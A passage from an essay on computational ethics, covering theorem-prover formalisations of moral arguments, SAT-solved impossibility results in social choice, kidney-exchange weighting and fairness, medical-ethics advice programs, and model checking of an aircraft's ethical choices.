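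One of the added premises is that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, it ought to come about if it can. The step from needing freedom to having a right to it depends on this premise. Many readers of Gewirth have wondered how my need for something could give you a duty not to take it away. The formal proof doesn't resolve their objection, but it identifies the premise they can reject. Another added premise, which strengthens the principle that "ought" implies "can", is that if something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible.

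The added premise about interference is stranger. It states that somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs isn't possible in the circumstances. Successful interference plausibly makes a thing impossible, but the premise also implies the reverse. If a rockfall leaves a hiker unable to walk, somebody must have interfered with her walking. The proof cites the whole equivalence when it moves from "my freedom and well-being ought to be possible" to "it ought to be that nobody interferes with them". There may be a proof that needs only the plausible half. Isabelle can't detect this problem because the axioms are its only information about what "interferes" means.

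### Double effect and the meaning of "means"

According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes the doctrine as a list of conditions. The act must not be forbidden in itself, and its net benefit must exceed a threshold. The agent must intend at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good ones.

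They tested these conditions on two trolley cases in which two people are about to die. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push one person in front of the trolley to stop it. The program computed that switching meets all the conditions and that pushing fails the last one, which matches the usual reading of the doctrine. The computations took about four seconds in total.

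To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every sentence about the people and things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the person on the side track, the trolley still turns and the two survive, so that person's death is a side effect. But nothing stops the trolley without the person who is pushed, so that death is a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this definition is "far from perfect", and counterexamples are easy to find. Suppose a signalwoman diverts the trolley onto the track where she is standing. Pulling the lever saves the two people, and her death is a side effect. But deleting every sentence about her also deletes the fact that she pulls the lever, so under this definition her death is a means. The program would report that the doctrine doesn't permit an act most people would call heroic.

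The test also depended on information that people supplied. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord told the program that the agent ought to save the two, and it derived the agent's intentions from that. They note that intentions can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Two self-driving cars might both hit a dog to avoid a person, but if one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only the other complies with the doctrine. They left out a condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation, because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have been the case. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) that researchers have also used the same formal system to model weakness of will and virtue ethics.

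### Kant's universal law in Isabelle

Kant's Formula of Universal Law is that you should act only on maxims that you could at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is a principle such as "When I need money, I will get a loan by falsely promising to repay it." On the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, a maxim fails the test if acting on it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone did so. The maxim about loans fails because nobody would lend money if everyone who needed it made false promises.

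In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added this rule to a conditional deontic logic in Isabelle and found that it leads to a contradiction if it applies to every maxim. The problem comes from maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast." If the rule prohibits this maxim, then given that you are eating breakfast, you ought not to be eating it. This means that in the best worlds where you eat breakfast, you don't eat it, which is a contradiction. Singh therefore limits the rule to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances don't already include the act and the goal. Singh found no discussion of this restriction in the literature on Kant, so formalising the rule exposed a gap in how philosophers had stated it.

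But the formal version of the restriction doesn't mean what it should. It requires both "if the circumstances hold, the goal is achieved" and "if the circumstances hold, the agent does the act" to be false. In the logic Singh uses, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So a maxim is well-formed in a given world only if the circumstances hold there, the goal isn't achieved and the agent doesn't do the act.

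Singh's proof that lying is wrong assumes that the maxim is well-formed for every person in every possible world, which implies that nobody ever acts on it. The statement "if everyone acted on this maxim, it would not achieve its goal" is then true merely because its first part is false, so the rule prohibits lying. The same reasoning would prohibit eating to stop being hungry. The proof does not use the two premises that Kant's argument depends on, that a lie can succeed only if somebody believes it and that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it.

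Singh also proves that joking is permissible, because a joke can be funny even if nobody believes it. But this proof makes the same assumption about well-formed maxims, which also implies that joking is prohibited. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the premises contradict each other, so anything follows from them. In a third proof, Singh concludes that you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is, but according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use its common-sense assumptions.

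The mistake looks easy to fix, though someone would then have to find new proofs. The restriction should say only that the circumstances *could* hold without the act or the goal, which has to be true in at least one world, not in all of them. Isabelle worked correctly, since the theorems do follow from the formal premises, and the search for a model had correctly shown that the rule was consistent. One useful safeguard is to remove each premise in turn and see whether the proof still works, because an argument about lying should not succeed without any premise about lying.

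*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) develops a different logic for the same rule, with proofs on paper. In Olson's version, someone who makes a false promise wills a world in which such promises both do and don't get money. The proof assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. This is untrue, because people lend money every day despite plenty of fraud. Olson acknowledges that promising can survive occasional abuse, and hopes to add expressions like "few" and "most" to the logic.

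The verdict also depends on how we describe the act. Olson concedes that the rule may permit a murder if we describe it, accurately, as destroying a collection of cells. Singh leaves open how to turn a real situation into a maxim. Both projects need somebody with moral judgement to choose the description, so they can't replace the sensitivity that Graff thinks rule-based machines lack.

A machine could also examine its own rules of inference. Lokhorst's *Computational Meta-ethics* (2011) argues that whether a robot's list of dos and don'ts is consistent can depend on the principles the robot reasons with, and proposes using theorem provers to let robots reason about those principles too. Jones's case shows why this could be useful.

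### Impossibility theorems found by computer

Arrow's conditions apply to a whole method of combining rankings, and computers are good at checking conditions like these. Suppose two voters rank three options without ties. Each voter has 6 possible rankings, so there are 36 combinations. A method assigns one of 6 results to each combination, so there are 6<sup>36</sup>, or about 10<sup>28</sup>, possible methods. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin translated Arrow's conditions into a long propositional formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), the solver took less than a second to show that no method meets all the conditions. A proof by induction extends the result to more voters and options.

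Tang and Lin then used a computer to discover a theorem that assumes only the independence condition. For any three options, a method that satisfies this condition must copy one voter's ranking, reverse one voter's ranking, or produce at most two different results. Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, find some of the older proofs of Arrow's theorem more insightful than the computer's, but doubt that anyone would have thought of the new theorem without a computer. A systematic search in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) produced 84 impossibility theorems about ranking sets of objects, some of them new.

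A more recent result concerns honesty and fairness. Suppose the members of a hospital committee each rank five patients, and a rule merges their rankings into one. We might want the rule to treat the members alike, respect any preference they all share, and give no member a way to bring the result closer to their own ranking by misreporting it. Two rankings are closer when they order fewer pairs of patients differently. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that no rule meets all three conditions if there are at least five patients and an even number of members, or four patients and a number of members divisible by four. A SAT solver found the proof. A human-readable version of one part takes more than twenty pages, so the proof assistant Isabelle also verified the whole theorem from the axioms.

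In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) settled a well-known question about dividing items that can't be split. Suppose three heirs share some paintings. We might require that if one heir envies another, removing any one painting from the envied share would end the envy. Such a division always exists for three people and up to seven items, but it may not exist for eight, even if extra items never make a share worse. A SAT solver helped find the first counterexample, and Akrami and colleagues then constructed one that people can check by hand. Three heirs can always achieve this kind of fairness by leaving out at most one item.

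Researchers can translate these conditions into code fairly safely because they are already mathematical. It is less clear that they capture fairness. If three heirs split some money equally, nobody envies anybody else's share, even if two of the heirs are rich and the third is destitute.

### Language models and the problem of translation

Language models now help with formal proofs in philosophy as well as in software. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Gödel's argument for the existence of God, had help from Anthropic's Claude with the Lean version and parts of the Isabelle version. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) formalises the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics*, which despite the title is mostly metaphysics, and uses checked countermodels to show that some propositions don't follow from others. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) is closer to moral theory. It gives a Lean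 proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that if your preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, you choose as if you were maximising the expected value of some quantity.

Formalisation has also helped in population ethics. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) uses Isabelle to examine the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Many people find this too radical. The formal version distinguishes a relation between possible worlds from a relation between the sentences that describe them, and suggests a less extreme solution that focuses on the relation between worlds. The distinction is easy to miss in English, where the argument uses "better than" for both relations.

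Language models can also translate English arguments into formal ones, but someone still has to judge whether the translation is accurate. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) describes automatically checking whether a formal sentence matches the original as a fundamental challenge. The problem arises even in arithmetic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that a theorem about multiplication is only as good as the proof assistant's definition of multiplication. It is easy to test that definition on a few calculations, but people may disagree about what counts as interference.

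Fuenmayor and Benzmüller recommend testing a set of axioms by checking which statements follow from it and which don't. For moral concepts, this means looking for consequences that nobody would accept, like the one about the hiker. A language model could generate thousands of such cases, and a proof assistant could work out what the axioms imply about each. People would still have to decide which implications are mistakes.

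## Questions about what to do in a limited domain

A doctor whose patient refuses treatment has to respond today, whether or not anyone has checked the principles of medical ethics for contradictions. Computation can sometimes help with practical questions like this. It is most likely to help when four conditions hold:

1. People can describe the options and list the features that matter.
2. People agree on a standard for choosing, or someone with the authority to set one has done so.
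3. The case is small enough to solve in the time available.
4. The system can pass unusual cases back to a person.

School admissions often meet all four conditions. Suppose a school has 90 places and 120 applicants, and the council gives priority to siblings of current pupils and then to whoever lives nearest. There are about 10<sup>28</sup> ways to fill the places, but a computer only has to sort 120 names. The council's standard may not be the fairest one possible, but parents know what it is and can vote against the councillors who chose it. If a child moves into foster care nearby just after the deadline, an appeal panel can decide the case.

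The last condition makes the first easier to meet, because the list of features can have gaps if a person handles the cases it doesn't cover. But somebody has to notice those cases. If the form asks only for an address and the names of siblings, the foster child's application looks like any other late one. The family therefore needs a way to reach the panel without going through the computer.

### Public decisions

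Graff doubts that machines can have full moral sensitivity but thinks they may be useful in restricted domains. Graff calls a system "functionally moral" if it reliably picks a morally acceptable option in some range of situations without being a full moral agent. The system is strong if the range is wide and weak if it is narrow. Graff thinks weak systems are the best we can hope for with foreseeable technology. They may work where we can list nearly all the features that could matter and state how they matter in rules without exceptions.

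Requiring rules to have no exceptions is stricter than necessary. If a person deals with the exceptions, the rules only have to be right about the remaining cases.

Graff suggests two rules of thumb for finding suitable domains. First, the domain should belong to public morality, where people act for an organisation such as a government body. A tax official knows little about most taxpayers and shouldn't favour the ones she does know, so fewer features are relevant to her decisions than to a friend's. Second, it should be a domain where we don't want officials to use their own discretion. Graff's example is disaster triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. Most countries use checklists or decision trees for this. In one common scheme, rescuers send everyone who can walk to one side, then check each remaining person's breathing, pulse and ability to follow a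 simple command. The moral decision about whom to put first is built into the scheme, so it doesn't depend on which rescuer arrives.

Even a public domain can need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Most had made innocent administrative mistakes. According to Graff, several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left officials too little freedom to assess individual cases. It is hard to write a rule that distinguishes carelessness from dishonesty. The scandal also suggests that passing a case to a person achieves little if that person has to follow the same checklist.

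Graff treats these as rules of thumb because other considerations can outweigh them. Driving calls for personal judgement, for example, but self-driving cars that sometimes make moral mistakes could still be justified if they save many lives.

### Kidney exchange

More than 90,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney in 2025, and most wait three to five years for one from a deceased donor, according to *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026). Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't compatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these patients trade donors.

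Suppose there are four pairs, A, B, C and D. A and B can swap donors. Alternatively, B, C and D can form a cycle, in which B's donor gives a kidney to C's patient, C's donor to D's patient, and D's donor to B's patient. B's donor can give only one kidney, so the exchange cannot do both. The swap produces two transplants and the cycle three. If the aim is to maximise the number of transplants, the exchange should choose the cycle, and A's patient gets no kidney.

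Now suppose few donors are compatible with A's patient. The exchange might give this patient's transplant a weight of 2.5 and every other transplant a weight of 1. The swap then scores 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 and the cycle still scores 3, so the exchange chooses the swap and the patients in C and D don't get transplants. Any weight above 2 has the same effect.

Real exchanges do this on a larger scale by integer programming. The program has a variable for each possible swap or cycle, set to 1 if the operations go ahead and 0 if they don't. It maximises the total weight while allowing each pair to take part at most once. Surgeons have to perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own relative had received a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. With 200 pairs, there are at most 19,900 possible swaps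 and about 2.6 million possible three-way cycles, which a computer can easily list. Finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, but exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands do it routinely.

The harder question is whether the weight should be 2.5. The answer may depend partly on a prediction. Suppose patients C and D would each have an 80% chance of getting a kidney later if passed over now, but patient A would have only a 10% chance. Choosing the cycle then leads to 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 transplants on average, and choosing the swap leads to 2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.6. Someone who cared only about the number of transplants should therefore choose the swap. Data about kidneys cannot settle the moral question of whether patient A should have priority even when this reduces the number of transplants in the long run.

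### Weights from a survey

Committees usually set these weights, often in an ad hoc way that outsiders can't follow. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to derive them from the public's judgements instead. They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The features people most often said it should consider were age, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, and general health. Eighty people named age, though the instructions had given it as an example. Only 18 named having dependents.

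The researchers then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs. The healthy young patient who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. Age did not always decide the choice, since the healthy old patient who rarely drank was chosen more often than the young heavy drinker with cancer.

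To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score *p<sub>i</sub>* so that the probability of someone choosing *i* over *j* is

*p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*).

The top patient scored 1 and the next, who differed only in having had cancer, scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. The ratio of about four to one between the scores reflects how many people would choose the first patient, not how much more important it is to save that patient. If everybody thought one patient had a very slightly stronger claim than another, everybody would choose that patient, and the ratio would be infinite.

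The choices also don't show whether saving one patient could matter more than saving two, since every question compared one patient with one other. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the weights to choose among the solutions that achieve it. In the example with four pairs, it would always pick the cycle. To justify a weight of 2.5, the researchers would have had to ask people a different question, such as whether to save one patient or two.

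Even as a tie-breaker, the weights made a large difference to some patients. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the program found matches for about 62% of pairs overall whether or not it used the weights. But with the weights, it matched the highest-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The exact scores hardly mattered, since the results were almost the same when the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993 in the same order. This is reassuring if people agree about the order and disagree only about the size of the gaps. That reassurance doesn't apply to a system that lets one patient outweigh two, because there changing a patient's weight from 1.9 to 2.1 can decide who gets a kidney.

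Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and doctors. Participants gave more weight to heavy drinking than to a past cancer. This calls for caution, because some may have thought that drinkers deserved a kidney less, rather than that they would benefit less from one. An exchange would have to decide whether to give drinkers lower priority on that ground.

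Breaking ties by general health can disadvantage poorer patients, as Awad and colleagues noticed. Suppose 60% of poorer patients and 30% of richer ones have another major illness, and the program breaks a tie between a poorer and a richer patient by choosing the healthier one, or by tossing a coin if they are equally healthy. The poorer patient is healthier in 12% of these ties and equally healthy in 46%. Winning half of the 46% brings the poorer patient's total to only 12 + 23 = 35%. This can happen even if nobody who answered a survey about health wanted it. Awad and colleagues would test for the disadvantage with data about real patients and revise the rule if necessary, as part of computational reflective equilibrium. They also suggest checking whether the disadvantage spreads, for example if untreated kidney failure makes it harder for someone to get a job.

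### Fairness and lotteries

Researchers have recently tried mostly to protect hard-to-match patients without giving up many transplants. An exchange reruns its program as new pairs arrive. If it maximises the number of transplants each time, it may keep passing over the same patients, as *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey of the field, explains.

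To measure the loss from avoiding this, researchers use the "price of fairness", the proportion of the best possible total that an exchange gives up to be fairer. In the four-pair example, choosing the swap gives up one of three transplants, so the price is a third. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) adds a fairness constraint based on a protected feature of patients, and finds in simulations that the price is relatively low. A large pool probably helps, because it tends to offer many solutions nearly as good as the best, whereas the example offers only two options. A low price makes the moral question less pressing, but some patients still miss out on a transplant they would otherwise have had.

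The survey describes research on the Dutch programme that considers maximising quality-adjusted life-years instead of the number of transplants. This measure counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and takes account of how much good each kidney does. But it tends to favour people who were young and healthy to begin with, so it could bring back the disadvantage for poorer patients.

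*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* proposes a lottery among the best solutions. Suppose pair Y can swap with either X or Z, but X and Z can't swap with each other. Both swaps produce two transplants, and a standard program may pick one because of some detail of how it searches. If it tosses a coin instead, X and Z each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With more pairs, the program can set the probabilities to be as fair as possible by a chosen measure.

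This doesn't help A in the earlier example, because only the cycle gives the maximum number of transplants and A isn't in it. The exchange could still choose the swap a quarter of the time, which would give A a 25% chance and lower the average number of transplants from 3 to 2.75. But someone would have to choose that proportion, which is much the same decision as choosing the weight.

### When a patient refuses treatment

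In kidney exchange, people choose the weights and the computer optimises. Anderson and Anderson wanted a computer to help find the standard itself, for doctors whose patients refuse treatment. The program learned a principle from four of the 18 kinds of case, using a score for each option on each duty. The scores range from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong fulfilment.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he may suffer complications, which are unlikely to be severe. The scores are:

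| | Respect autonomy | Prevent harm | Promote welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his decision | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Simply adding up the scores gives 0 for accepting and 1 for trying again. But according to the Andersons, medical ethicists would say the doctor should accept his decision. The principle their program learned agrees with the ethicists, because under it the doctor should accept every fully autonomous decision. That settles nine of the 18 kinds of case, and the other nine are as follows:

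| If the doctor accepts | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | accept | accept | challenge |
| Some harm | challenge | challenge | challenge |
| Great harm | challenge | challenge | challenge |

Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weighted scores can't reproduce all of the principle's answers. Suppose a patient's decision isn't fully autonomous, accepting it would do some harm, and no benefit is at stake. Accepting scores +1 for autonomy and −1 for harm, while trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1 and +1. Trying again is 2 points worse for autonomy and 2 points better for harm, and the doctor should try again, so harm must have more weight than autonomy. Now suppose the decision is fully autonomous and accepting it would do great harm. Accepting scores +2 and −2, while trying again scores −1 and +2. Trying again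 is now 3 points worse for autonomy and 4 points better for harm, so if harm has more weight, the doctor should again try to change the patient's mind. But under the principle, the doctor should accept a fully autonomous decision however great the harm. A programmer who assumed that duties always have fixed weights could therefore never have found this principle.

Graff thinks systems that learn from examples are unreliable even in restricted domains, because they may continue the examples in a way we wouldn't. Here an ethicist can catch any such mistakes by reading all 18 answers, which takes a few minutes. The difficulty is deciding which of the 18 cases a real patient belongs to. Nallur illustrates the same research with a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. In this example, his decision isn't fully autonomous because he may not foresee the consequences, so the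 doctor should try again. The two patients refused the same kind of drug, but the advice differs because somebody judged one decision to be fully autonomous and the other not. This is probably the hardest moral judgement in either case, and the program receives it as an input.

The Andersons used the principle in two programs. Users of MedEthEx answer questions about a case and get advice, but Nallur notes that nobody has tested it with users in a real setting. EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to tell a supervisor that he has refused it. A doctor enters how much harm missing the dose could do and how soon, and the program gives that harm more weight as the hours pass. The principle came from cases about doctors, and in EthEl telling the supervisor takes the place of a doctor trying again. But a patient who doesn't mind a doctor asking twice might object strongly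 to a machine reporting him, so the ethicists who agreed about the doctors' cases might not agree about EthEl's.

The same researchers later built GenEth, which has been used in experiments with a small humanoid robot. Dennis and Fisher (2018) report in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the robot chose among six actions, such as charging its battery or reminding a patient to take medicine, by comparing their scores for eight features. That many features can produce far too many combinations for an ethicist to read.

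### Checking an aircraft's plans

An unmanned aircraft whose brakes have just failed has no time to refer the decision to a person, so people have to decide in advance what standard it will follow and check what that standard will lead to. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, does this by ranking the aircraft's ethical concerns. In one example, the concerns from least to most serious are damaging the aircraft itself, hitting airport equipment, hitting a person, and hitting a manned aircraft.

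The aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and hitting the runway lights. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff. Carrying straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway. The program compares plans by the most serious concern each one violates, and uses less serious ones only to break ties. It therefore turns the aircraft left, although this violates two concerns and carrying straight on violates only one.

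The ranking ignores how likely or how bad a violation is. A one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person counts as worse than certain destruction of the aircraft, and hitting one person counts as no better than hitting ten. This makes the program easy to check, but its choices are sometimes plainly wrong. The paper's printed code numbers the concerns for this example in the opposite order to the text. With that numbering, the aircraft would fly straight into the manned one under the paper's own rule for comparing plans. This is presumably a slip, since Dennis and colleagues report that the aircraft turned left. But Nallur warns, about a different robot, that a typing error could completely reverse its priorities.

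The researchers look for such mistakes by model checking, in which a computer goes through every possible run of a model of the system and tests whether a property always holds. In a second example, an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. A field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field may each be available or not, which gives 16 combinations. The computer checked, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field. As Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) explain in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, such a check can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". If it mistakes a crowded field for an empty one, it will land there, and the proof will still be correct.

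The standard can also be at fault. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that the two had programmed to follow the doctrine of double effect. In a simulated fire at night, it should have turned on the lights and told everyone to leave. But the programmers had given the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity. People couldn't leave in the dark, so the lights were a means of getting them out. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, so the house didn't evacuate anyone.

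Each part of this standard looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. They therefore recommend checking a system against particular situations as well as its own rules, for example by testing whether the house always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. The smart home researchers couldn't agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights, not as a means to anything. This solves the problem in the smart home, but the programmer has to know in advance which description of a bad effect will give the right answer.

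### Simulating ethical theories

Some machines use simulation to predict the results of their options. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey describes robots that simulate where nearby people are heading, then score each option partly by how close anyone would end up to danger. This works for collisions, but Dennis and Fisher point out that a robot couldn't use it to determine whether an action threatened someone's autonomy.

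Researchers have also simulated whole societies to study ethical theories. *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (Lasquety-Reyes, 2023) argues that philosophers should make more use of agent-based models, which simulate many simple individuals interacting. Thomas Schelling used such a model in the 1970s to show that a neighbourhood can become segregated by race even if nobody wants that, as long as people prefer not to be in a very small minority. This is hard to foresee from the preferences alone, and experimenting on real neighbourhoods would be wrong.

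According to Lasquety-Reyes, Mascaro and colleagues built the first agent-based simulation of an ethical theory in 2010. Its agents move, eat, reproduce and pass on their behaviour. To judge a kind of act by act utilitarianism, they ran the simulation with and without that act and compared the total health of the population. By this measure, suicide and abortion were ethical in some extreme conditions, such as a severe food shortage, but rape was always unethical.

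The programmers had to decide how much each act changed an agent's health. They set the effect of rape at −70 for the victim and +5 for the attacker, before counting any burden of raising a child, so the simulation's verdict against rape is unsurprising. Anyone who thinks rape would be wrong whatever the attacker gained will also think this verdict rests on the wrong reason. The results about food shortages are more informative because they depend on how the population changes over thousands of simulated years, but they also depend on numbers that somebody chose.

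Peter Danielson's earlier computer tournaments, which Lasquety-Reyes also describes, tested David Gauthier's theory of when it is rational to cooperate. The players faced a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one moves after the other. Gauthier's player, which cooperates with anyone who cooperates, did well. But in mixed populations, a player that cooperates only when this is both necessary and sufficient to get the other to cooperate did better. This player exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. The tournaments show which strategy wins, but most people wouldn't conclude from this that it is right to exploit unconditional cooperators.

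Simulation is most useful when people have already chosen the standard and want to know what a policy will lead to, as Freedman and colleagues did with their tie-breaker.

### Questions that fail the conditions

Many moral questions fail at least one of the four conditions. For example, a legislature considering assisted dying can list its options, but its members disagree about the standard. They can set one by voting, and that vote is the most important moral decision. A computer might then help check whether an application meets the rules.

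Other questions meet almost none of the conditions. Suppose an old friend whose business has failed asks you for a third loan. You could lend her the money, refuse, give it to her outright or offer her your spare room, but the best response may be something neither of you has thought of. It may matter that she looked after you when your father died, that she never repaid the second loan, or that she could hardly bring herself to ask. You couldn't list in advance which parts of this history should count.

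There is also no agreed standard, and nobody has the authority to set one. Adopting one yourself might be a mistake. Patients waiting for a kidney can reasonably demand that an exchange apply the same published rule to all of them, but your friend might be hurt to learn that you had scored her request. Graff quotes Nussbaum's view that part of what matters is to treat a friend as "a unique nonreplaceable being". A program could work out how much you can afford to lend, which is useful to know before you talk to her. But if it left the rest of the decision to a person, you would have to make it yourself.
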